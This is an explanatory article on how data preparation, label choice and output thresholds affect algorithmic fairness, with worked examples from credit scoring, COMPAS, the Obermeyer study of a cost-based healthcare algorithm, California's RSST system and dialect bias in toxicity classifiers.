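# How data preparation and output adjustment shape the fairness of algorithms

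## Where choices are made between raw records and a decision

Banks, courts, hospitals, employers and welfare offices use statistical models to score people. A model takes an organisation's records about a person and returns a number, usually an estimate of how likely some outcome is, such as that a borrower will stop paying or a defendant will be arrested again. The decision is then made automatically from the number or by an official who sees it. Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether these scores treat groups of people fairly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the field began with a dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as risky far more often than white ones.

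The model sits in the middle of a longer process, though arguments about fairness tend to centre on it. Pre-processing is everything people do to data before they train a model: selecting, labelling, cleaning, recoding and weighting records. Post-processing is everything they do to the model's output before anyone uses it, such as setting cut-offs, grouping scores into bands, combining several scores into one or adjusting scores by group. Many technical papers use the two words more narrowly, for deliberate fairness corrections at those stages. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) sorted about 300 research papers by the stage they dealt with. Most of the effort had gone into modelling, and much less into how people frame the problem or use the score.

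### One loan application, step by step

When a woman applies to a bank for a car loan, the bank wants to know whether she will pay it back. A model that predicts this needs a recorded outcome to predict, called the label, so someone had to decide long before she applied what "pay it back" means. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multi-Target Multiplicity* that a lender has to choose how many months of missed payments count as a default. In *What Are Credit Scores Actually Designed to Do?*, the score maker VantageScore gives the usual US definition for scores built on credit-bureau files as 90 or more days late on any obligation within 24 months.

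Other definitions are in use. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) measured performance over 18 months for its own model. It also described two commercial scores, TransRisk, which predicted serious delinquency on at least one of a person's existing accounts, and the VantageScore of that time, which predicted it for an account picked at random. Somebody with eight accounts, one of them in serious arrears, counts as delinquent under TransRisk's definition but has a one-in-eight chance of counting under VantageScore's. Whatever the definition, the label is a proxy, a measured substitute for what matters. The bank cares about its losses and the applicant about whether she can carry the debt, and "90 days late" stands in for both. The definition can also change which groups benefit. In *FairTargetSim* (2024), an interactive simulator of applicant selection, changing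 the definition of the outcome often greatly changed the make-up of the selected group.

Next the model builder collects records and labels them. FICO, the best-known US score maker, describes its method in *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2*. FICO takes two snapshots of each person's credit file, 24 months apart, draws the predictors from the earlier one and uses the later one to sort people into good and bad payers. Because bad payers are scarce, builders often over-represent troubled accounts in the sample, and the Federal Reserve cites a rule of thumb of at least 1,500 defaults.

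The model's builder must choose how to treat people whom lenders turned down in the past, since they have no repayment record on the loans they never got. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) calls this the problem of selective labels and describes two responses. The builder can fit the model to accepted borrowers and assume that it works for everyone else, or can assume that the people whom lenders refused would have defaulted. Either assumption could be wrong. Bank records also omit loans repaid through informal channels, which immigrant communities have historically used more. If the applicant's family borrowed that way, her file understates her credit history.

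The builder then cleans the records, which have gaps and contradictions. The builder can drop an incomplete record or fill in the missing value with an estimate, which is called imputation. The builder also has to decide what counts as missing. For example, the Federal Reserve matched credit records to Social Security data to study how scores differed between demographic groups. If the match implied that a person was under 15 or over 100, or had taken out credit before the age of 15, the researchers suspected that they had joined two different people's files. They could have discarded only the age, but they treated age, race, ethnicity and sex all as missing, for about 2% of the sample.

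Recoding also involves a choice. Before 1981 the Social Security form offered three options for race ("White", "Black" and "Other"), and from 1981 it offered five. The Federal Reserve wanted the finer categories, so it used a statistical model to estimate which of the five an earlier applicant would have picked. Using the three old categories for everyone would have needed less guesswork, but the analysis could not then have treated Hispanic and Asian borrowers as separate groups.

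Race was used here only to check the scores. In US lending, race is a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. The Federal Reserve (2010) explains that a lender may not use a scoring system that considers race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, but the system may consider age if it meets certain statistical standards.

Before training, the builder may also reweight the records, giving some more influence than others. If troubled accounts are overrepresented in the sample, the builder can use weights to restore their true proportion among the bank's customers or leave them with their extra influence.

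Training searches for the combination of inputs that best predicts the label in past records. Developers also choose how simple the model should be. A points system, in which each characteristic adds a whole number to the total, lets a loan officer see why an applicant scored badly and notice when the result makes no sense. A more flexible model may predict better but be harder to inspect. Developers often compare models by their AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case (here, a defaulter) above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC measures only how well a model ranks people, so it can't be used to choose the cutoff between yes and no.

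That line is the threshold, or cut-off, the score at or above which the bank treats a person as a positive case. A profit-seeking lender can calculate it. If a repaid loan earns 1 unit and a defaulted loan loses 20, lending is profitable when the chance of default is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. But this calculation counts only the bank's money. In *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021) note that a wrongly refused applicant loses a chance to improve her position, while one who gets a loan she cannot repay ends up in debt, with worse access to credit afterwards. Researchers sometimes set the threshold without considering money. *The more the merrier* (2025), a credit-scoring study, uses the threshold that maximises balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of good and bad payers that the model classifies correctly. These rules need not give the same cut-off.

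The last choice before the decision is whether to show the person making it the score, a label or both. FICO labels scores below 580 "Poor", 580 to 669 "Fair", 670 to 739 "Good" and 740 to 799 "Very Good". A loan officer who sees only the label will see a customer with a score of 670 as equivalent to one with 739, but different from one with 669.

### Counting the errors

Once the bank sets a threshold, every applicant falls into one of the four cells of a confusion matrix. Here the bank flags people it expects to default, so "positive" means "flagged as a likely defaulter".

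| | The model flags the person | The model does not flag the person |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | True positive | False negative |
| Would repay | False positive | True negative |

Researchers decide by convention which outcome to call positive. Mitchell and colleagues count repayment as positive, so a false positive in their tables is a loan to someone who then defaults. A reader comparing two studies has to check which outcome each one calls positive, because a false positive can harm the person being assessed in one study and benefit them in the other.

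The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome. The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags, and the false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom it flags. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who don't have the outcome. It is easy to confuse with the false positive share, which is the share of everyone in the group whom the model wrongly flags. The false positive rate, false discovery rate and false positive share all have the number of wrongly flagged people as the numerator and differ only in the denominator.

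Fairness measures compare a model's results between groups. Statistical parity holds when every group is selected at the same rate, whatever its base rate. Equalised odds, sometimes called separation, holds when true and false positive rates are the same in every group. The equalised odds difference measures how far a model falls short of this by taking the larger of the between-group gaps in the two rates, and runs from 0 (equal) to 1. Calibration holds when a given score means the same chance of the outcome in every group.

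Take two groups of 100 applicants. Half of Group A would default, and a fifth of Group B would. The model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| True positive rate | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Selection rate (everyone flagged) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |
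| Flagged rightly | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| False discovery rate | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| False positive share | 10 of 100 (10%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

Equalised odds holds exactly, so the equalised odds difference is 0. Calibration fails if the flag is treated as a score with two values. Among flagged people, 80% in Group A would default, against 50% in Group B. Among unflagged people, 10 of the 50 in Group A would default (20%), against 4 of the 68 in Group B (about 6%). Statistical parity also fails, because 50% of Group A were flagged, against 32% of Group B.

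### Why the measures conflict

The difference in base rates causes the problem. Group B has 80 people who would repay, so a 20% error rate among them produces 16 false alarms, and it has only 20 defaulters for the model to catch. Group A has 50 of each. Because the groups have a different mix of repayers and defaulters, identical error rates cannot give them identical proportions of right and wrong flags.

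Suppose the bank requires flags in Group B to be right 80% of the time too, and manages this while still catching 16 of the 20 defaulters. It can then wrongly flag only 4 of the 80 repayers, a false positive rate of 5%. A creditworthy person in Group A is now four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in Group B, and the equalised odds difference has risen from 0 to 0.15. Equalising the selection rates does no better. If the bank flags 50 people in Group B to match Group A, at least 30 of them would have repaid, because the group contains only 20 defaulters.

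Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this holds in general with a single equation. Write *p* for a group's base rate and *v* for the share of its flagged members whom the model flags rightly. Then:

false positive rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) ÷ *v*] × true positive rate

For Group A, this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and for Group B, it gives 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.2. If two groups have the same *v* but different base rates, their true and false positive rates cannot both match under this equation unless the model makes no false alarms.

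Chouldechova's data came from the dispute over COMPAS. In the Florida records that ProPublica had published, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black and 23% of white defendants as high risk, and ProPublica objected to this gap. Among those who did reoffend, it had not rated 28% of Black and 48% of white defendants as high risk. By the equation, these figures imply that a high-risk rating was right about 62% of the time for Black defendants and 59% for white ones. Northpointe, the tool's maker, cited this near-equality in its defence, and both sides' figures were correct.

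The other 2016 proof, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016), applies to scores that estimate a probability and does not depend on a cut-off. It considers three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the outcome, and the same average score in both groups for people who do not. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect, and it can come close to meeting them only when one of those exceptions is close to true. The proof makes no assumption about who or what assigns the scores, so it applies to human judges as well as programs.

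Calibration differs slightly from equal hit rates above a cut-off. Chouldechova (2016) treated the two as the same requirement, but the longer version, Chouldechova (2017), separates them. A score can be calibrated at every value and still produce flags that are correct more often in one group, because one group's flagged members may cluster just above the cut-off while the other's score far above it.

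The practical effect of this conflict is less settled. Kozodoi and colleagues compared fairness corrections on seven real credit data sets and found that a lender can approximately satisfy several criteria at once, and can reduce discrimination while giving up fairly little profit. This is consistent with the theorems, which allow the criteria to nearly agree when groups have similar base rates. The result also depends on how equalised odds is measured. They averaged the signed gaps between groups in false positive rate and true positive rate. If one group's false positive rate is 10 points higher and its true positive rate is 10 points lower, the gaps cancel and their measure is zero, whereas the equalised odds difference would be 0.10.

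Green and Hu, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, raise the more basic objection that a conflict between statistical measures does not prove fairness is impossible. That seems right, but the measures still conflict mathematically, so an organisation that judges its model by them has to decide which to give up.

### Choices, errors and chance

A choice is value-laden when the evidence leaves it open and someone decides it, knowingly or not, based on which outcomes or errors they think matter more. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of US credit reports, which drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type. Data can show how much an eight-year-old bankruptcy raises the risk of default, but not how long it should count against a borrower. Whoever sets the period is weighing the borrower's fresh start against the lender's losses. In *Algorithmic bias*, Fazelpour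 and Danks (2021) argue that many of the steps between data and decision involve such judgements.

A plain error is different, because checking the facts is enough to settle it. Credit agencies sometimes receive a report with the wrong Social Security number and have to work out whose file it belongs in. If an agency puts a stranger's missed payments into the car buyer's file, it should remove them, and it doesn't have to weigh one outcome against another to decide this.

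Chance can also affect a decision, without anyone making a judgement or a mistake. A builder usually divides the records at random, trains the model on one part and tests it on the rest. Another random division gives a slightly different model, and an applicant near the cut-off may pass under one and fail under the other. Watson-Daniels and colleagues offer a way to count such people. They fix the number of places available, take all the models that perform within a small margin of the best one, and call a person "flippable" if any of those models would reverse the decision.

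Fairness measures vary for the same reason, especially in small groups. In the worked example, missing one more defaulter lowers the true positive rate by 2 points in Group A and by 5 points in Group B. A gap of a few points between two versions of a model may therefore be due to chance. Repeating the test helps distinguish chance from a real difference. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024), for example, averages its fairness results over 10 random divisions of the data before comparing ways of preparing the records.

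The bank is still responsible for deciding how to handle flippable applicants, even though chance affects their outcomes. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that people generally dislike it when developers ignore disagreement between models and use just one. The alternatives it lists include passing such cases to a human, combining several models and drawing lots.

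## Choosing what to predict: health costs as a stand-in for medical need

US hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems rely on commercial algorithms to find the patients who should get them. Industry estimates suggest that health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

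Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of these tools at a large academic hospital. They did not name the product, but GovTech's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. Vendors usually keep such algorithms secret, but the researchers had the inputs, scores, label and data on patients' later health, so they could trace a disparity to its source.

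Ideally, a programme would enrol the patients it would help most. That is hard to estimate, because it means comparing how each patient would fare with and without the extra care. Health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most, and try to predict need, which is easier. Obermeyer (2024) told the US Senate Finance Committee in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* that health data sets have no variable called "future health needs", so developers used future health spending. They were therefore using cost as a stand-in for need, which was already a stand-in for benefit.

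The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. It left out race, so the disparity could not have come from an explicit race adjustment like those in some medical formulas. This hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, their doctor received background information and a prompt to consider enrolment.

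### Sicker at the same score

The study covered the years 2013 to 2015 and included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white and no other race. All had insurance, 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers older people. Obermeyer and colleagues compared each score with the patient's health in the year the score was meant to predict. They measured health mainly by the number of active chronic conditions, but also used test results for blood pressure, diabetes, cholesterol, kidney function and anaemia.

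At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients, with an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. Black patients also had worse test results at every level of the score. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher than that of white patients with the same score, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier clinical research, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that these gaps imply differences in death rates of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

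They then simulated who would get places in the programme if the gap disappeared. They compared a white patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. With a cut-off at the 97th percentile, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

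The second figure measures how large the gap was. It comes from a simulation that used patients' actual illnesses, which nobody knows in advance, and moved places in only one direction, from white patients to Black ones. A hospital that retrained the model on a better label would see a smaller change. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) misreads the figure as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need.

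### Why spending understates need

Black patients in the study had nearly 60% more active conditions than white patients on average (1.90 against 1.20), but their costs were only 12% higher ($8,442 a year against $7,540). Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, and among patients with the same specific illnesses, $1,144 less. A model that predicts cost would therefore not necessarily favour Black patients, even though their average costs were higher. Black patients also had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

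Obermeyer and colleagues took their explanations from earlier research. Poorer patients can have trouble getting to a clinic or taking time away from work or children, even with insurance. Race may also matter directly, through Black patients' distrust of the health system or doctors' perceptions of them. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. The hospital's data could not be used to determine how much each of these factors mattered. Their relative importance made no difference to the algorithm, because any barrier to getting needed care lowers a patient's costs. Obermeyer made the same point to the Senate about poorer, rural and less-educated patients.

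### A model that passed its own test

The algorithm's scores were well calibrated for cost, meaning that Black and white patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who tested the model only against cost, the label it was trained to predict, would have passed it. UnitedHealth defended the model on this ground, saying that the researchers had confirmed it was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do."

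Comparing selection rates would have been even more misleading. Black patients made up 12% of the sample but about 18% of those above the automatic cut-off, so a check for statistical parity would have shown the algorithm selecting them more often than white patients. Only a comparison with patients' health, which the algorithm did not predict, revealed the problem.

In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it, GovTech reported. They did not accept that predicting cost well was enough. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue more generally that an audit may certify an unequal policy if it starts after an institution has chosen its objective. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes a separate test of whether a proxy is valid. If a model fails this test, its developers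 need to reconsider what they are predicting, even if the model passed a fairness evaluation.

### Three labels on the same data

Obermeyer and colleagues next trained three models of their own, which differed only in the label. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. None used race. The researchers trained each model on a random two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

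| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models performed fairly similarly, even on outcomes they had not been trained to predict. The make-up of the selected group varied much more, and the Black share nearly doubled between the first row and the last. The 26.7% is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve by changing the label than the simulated 46.5%, because it comes from a model that used only information available at the time of scoring.

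Doctors had the final say on many enrolments, but they corrected the bias in the scores only slightly, if at all. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients with similar scores at random, the figure would have been 18.3%. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that doctors redressed a small part of the bias, but their significance test (P = 0.83) did not rule out chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same bands of scores would have given 26.9%.

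After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the work on its own national data from 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same pattern. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the sample, inputs or training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

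That is a large improvement for a change to one variable. But the test somewhat favoured the new label, because the label included health and the researchers judged the result by a measure of health. They said they hoped to include the improvement in a later version of the product. In written testimony in 2024, Obermeyer said that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today", but at the hearing, according to KFF Health News' *The Health 202*, he said it was unclear whether this one was still on the market.

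### The case for cost

Cost has advantages as a label. Every insurer records it in the same units for every patient, whereas health has many dimensions and no single agreed measure. Cost was also the industry standard. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. A vendor that switched to predicting illness would probably have done worse in that comparison.

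Cost also matters to the organisations that buy these tools. Many hospitals have contracts with insurers that make them bear part of the financial risk when patients need expensive care. These hospitals have a sensible reason to identify the patients who will cost most, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the programme exists partly to save money.

But even a hospital that cares only about money has reason to doubt total cost as a label. Care-management programmes save money mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and they tend to raise spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that wants savings should therefore predict avoidable costs. The patients selected by a model trained on avoidable costs account for 21.5% of those costs, compared with 18.7% for a model trained on total cost, and more of them are Black. Even for the chronic-conditions model, the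 share is 18.2%, almost the same as for the total-cost model. So a hospital that drops total cost mostly loses accuracy about spending that the programme was unlikely to prevent.

How much of a mistake it was to predict cost depends on what the developer said the score meant. An insurer that wants to forecast spending can correctly use cost as its label. But presenting that forecast as a measure of need is a factual mistake, and in his testimony Obermeyer asked public health programmes to stop paying for forecasts presented this way. He proposed that developers should not be able to market algorithms that predict cost as predicting "health risks" or "health needs", as many then did. Even if developers described their algorithms accurately, hospitals would still have to decide how to weigh savings against illness.

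### Every replacement is also a proxy

A count of chronic conditions reflects need more closely than cost does, but still imperfectly. A condition generally enters the records only if the patient sees a doctor who diagnoses it. Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year against 4.9) despite being sicker, so some of their illnesses may never have been recorded. If so, the count understates how much sicker they were. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, a 2026 review, adds that clinicians' judgement and limited resources can influence recorded diagnoses, so the recorded difference between groups may be larger than the actual difference in disease.

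Avoidable cost has a different weakness. People who cannot easily see a primary care doctor may go to an emergency department instead, so the measure reflects poor access to care as well as severe illness. That might be acceptable for this programme, since better access is part of what it offers, but it would be a serious flaw in a study of how common a disease is.

Test results avoid some of these problems, but they depend on which measurement a doctor thinks is relevant. A presentation published by the National Academies gives an example from arthritis. Doctors grade knee damage from X-rays, and Black patients report more pain than white patients with the same grade. A model trained to reproduce the doctors' grades would miss whatever the grades miss. Researchers instead trained a model to predict patients' reported pain, a more subjective label, from the X-rays alone. Its predictions explained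 much of the gap in pain, which suggests that the X-rays contained signs of painful damage that the standard grading missed.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) treats measurement bias as inevitable, and as most serious when it skews labels against an already vulnerable group. This standard is more useful than requiring a perfect label, because a developer can compare the available labels to see which groups each one disadvantages. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) tested a method called AEquity on the three labels from the hospital study. It found that AEquity could identify the least biased label from only 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available, though the method can only choose among outcomes that have been recorded.

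### When more information makes a score worse

Developers often give a model every input they have because they expect useful information to improve it and useless information to do no harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, showed that this approach can fail under label bias, which they define as a systematic error in the recorded outcome. Examples include using health spending as a stand-in for medical need, arrest for crime, and, in child welfare, foster placement for harm.

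Their main example compares two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Where there are more police, it takes fewer offences to be arrested that many times, so this person has probably offended less. If neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, this person is also less likely to offend in future, yet more likely to be arrested. A model trained on arrests will use the neighbourhood to raise this person's score, which makes it better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

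The general result is a short piece of algebra. Suppose a developer has some inputs and is thinking of adding another. Among people who are identical on the original inputs, let *S* be the average variance of the fuller model's predictions, and let *C* be the average covariance between those predictions and the true outcome. With enough data to fit both models well, adding the input changes the mean squared error, measured against the true outcome, by:

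change in error = *S* − 2*C*

If the label is the true outcome, *C* equals *S* and the change is −*S*, so the extra input can only help or make no difference. The same is true if the label differs from the true outcome only by random noise. If the label is biased, *C* can be smaller than *S*. The extra input makes the score worse if *C* is less than half of *S*, and it pushes predictions in the wrong direction if *C* is negative.

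Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried this on a synthetic version of the hospital data, which Obermeyer's team had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 inputs covering current health, past spending and demographics, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model selected more of these patients at every programme size, and also more Black patients. Because the researchers removed past spending, age, sex and race together, the result does not show which of them made the larger model perform worse. Impact Pro already left out race, so the benefit of trimming its inputs could differ.

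A developer who has only the biased label can't run this test, because it requires the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate actual offending in a second case study, which covered 25,918 people arrested for felonies in one US county. Whether including an area's policing level helped or hurt depended on how they assumed policing was related to crime. They recommend collecting the true outcome for at least a small sample where possible. Otherwise, developers have to choose inputs based on a theory of how the label came about.

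### Labels in a current system

California has built a system that does not rely on cost to measure risk. The state's Department of Health Care Services (DHCS) runs Medi-Cal, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. DHCS's *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2026) describes an algorithm, RSST, that sorts Medi-Cal members into low, medium-rising and high risk each month. According to DHCS's *About RSST*, managed care plans must use these tiers from 1 January 2027 to decide which members to contact first.

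RSST has five models for adults, five for children, and three for pregnancy and the period after it. The five models for each age group have separate labels for harmful events in physical health, harmful events in behavioural health, underuse of physical health care, underuse of behavioural health care, and social risk. The underuse labels directly address the problem at the hospital. DHCS notes that people who need care but don't get it can look low-risk in a model built around heavy users. It reports that many adults are now in the high-risk tier because of predicted underuse.

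With several labels, the state doesn't have to pick a single stand-in for need, but it still has to decide how much each label counts. DHCS wanted no more than about 10% of members in the high-risk tier and considered three ways of dividing the places. It could let every model flag the same number of people, set the cut-offs so that every model identified the same share of cases of its own outcome, or identify as many cases as possible overall, which would favour the most accurate models. It chose the second. Under that rule, the adult high-risk tier includes 23% of the people who go on to have one of the outcomes, and about 57% of the people in the tier have one within a year.

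DHCS also checked performance by race, ethnicity, language, age, sex and whether the member had recently enrolled. The chosen rule met DHCS's equity standard for all but one subgroup among adults and one among children. The children's models did slightly worse for boys because the underuse label included preventive care that only girls receive. DHCS attributes this to the way it defined the outcome "rather than model bias". That distinction offers little reassurance, since the disparity at the hospital also came from the definition of the outcome. The subgroup checks compare RSST's predictions with its own labels, so they would miss any need that does not appear in the claims and eligibility records.

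## Labelling and filtering text: how dialect comes to count as toxic

The developers of the hospital algorithm took their label from billing records. Developers of software that detects abusive language have no such records, so they pay people, called annotators, to read posts and say which ones are abusive. A model trained on their answers can screen posts on a social network. It can also screen the web pages used to train a language model, a program that learns to write by predicting the next word in a huge collection of documents. The annotators' judgments can therefore affect what a language model learns from.

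Much of the research on this problem concerns African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own consistent grammar that many, but not all, Black Americans speak. Some words that sound like insults to outsiders are harmless among its speakers. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Perspective, a toxicity detector built by Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in AAE, a score of 95%.

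### Tweets that annotators called offensive

Sap and colleagues studied two collections of tweets that researchers often use to train such detectors. Crowd workers had labelled about 25,000 tweets in the first as hate speech, offensive or neither, and about 100,000 in the second as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Twitter does not record users' race, so the researchers estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, using a model trained on 60 million tweets matched to census data by location. The more a tweet looked like AAE, the more likely crowd workers were to label it offensive in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) or abusive in the second (0.35).

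These correlations could exist without bias if the AAE tweets in the collections really were more abusive. The first collection's builders had searched Twitter for terms from a database of hate speech, so its tweets were not a representative sample of either dialect. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects, and acknowledged that testing this assumption would require a deep understanding of each community's norms.

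They next trained a classifier on each collection and compared its errors between dialects.

| Error on test tweets | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| First collection: wrongly called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Second collection: wrongly called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| First collection: wrongly called harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Second collection: wrongly called harmless | 4.2% | 30.5% |

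The first two rows are false positive rates, measured against the annotators' own labels. If annotators wrongly labelled a tweet offensive and the classifier agreed, that counts as a correct prediction. The classifiers were therefore adding to any bias already in the labels.

Overall accuracy would have hidden the problem. The first classifier was right about 94.3% of AAE tweets and only 87.5% of white-aligned ones, even though it flagged nearly half of the inoffensive AAE tweets. Its accuracy on AAE tweets could be this high only because so few of them were labelled inoffensive. That accuracy and the share of inoffensive AAE tweets it flagged together imply that annotators had called at least 87% of the AAE tweets in the test set offensive.

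The classifiers behaved similarly on tweets from outside the two collections. One set came from 4,132 survey participants who had stated their own race, so the comparison did not depend on guessing dialect. The first classifier estimated the average chance that a tweet was offensive at 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets, and each predicted abuse at a substantially higher rate in AAE.

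### What annotators are asked

Sap and colleagues then ran an experiment to see whether annotators would judge AAE tweets differently if they knew the dialect. They took 1,351 tweets and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to say whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. One group saw only the tweet. A second also saw the dialect the software had detected, and a third saw the tweet with a note that the author was probably Black. Five people in each group rated each tweet. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

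| What annotators saw | Offensive to you | Offensive to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Both kinds of information lowered annotators' ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone. Only the note about race made a statistically significant difference to ratings of whether the tweet offended the annotators themselves. The wording of the question had a larger effect than the notes. Among annotators who saw only the tweet, "yes" answers were almost 16 percentage points more common when the question was about anyone than about themselves.

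The experiment does not isolate the effect of knowing the dialect. The instructions for the second and third groups also explained that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and gave examples that AAE speakers consider harmless. Annotators may have simply followed this guidance, or wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, as the researchers suggest. This may not matter much to a company writing instructions, since it could give the same guidance. But it makes the result weaker evidence about why the original annotators rated AAE tweets as they did.

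Annotators' beliefs partly explain why dialect is labelled toxic. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, describes research in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black language were closer to the ratings of annotators who held more racist beliefs.

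Even when annotators are unbiased, a developer has to decide whether to ask them what a post contains or whether it breaks a rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether annotators answer the two questions the same way. They invented four sets of rules: a dress code, a school meals policy, a pet policy for an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum. The forum guidelines banned comments that were negative about race or other sensitive characteristics, threatened someone or used obscene language.

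One group of participants answered three factual questions about each comment, such as whether it contained obscene language, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if any answer was yes. Another group read the rule, said whether the comment broke it and then gave their reasons. Each group gave 20 judgements on each of 2,000 comments, and the researchers did the same with photographs for the other three rules.

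Participants found fewer violations when the question was about the rule, although logically the two methods should find the same number. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. The difference was statistically significant for 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of individual meals. The gap remained when another group learned what the judgements were for (in the forum case, whether a comment was "respectful") before answering the factual questions. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone.

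Models trained on the factual answers were less accurate at predicting judgements about the rule and reported too many violations. Accuracy fell by as much as it did when 20% to 40% random noise was added to the labels. For the forum comments, switching to labels based on the rule improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%. These tests treat people's judgements about the rule as the correct answers, which favours models trained on such judgements. This standard is reasonable if the aim is to enforce a rule as people would.

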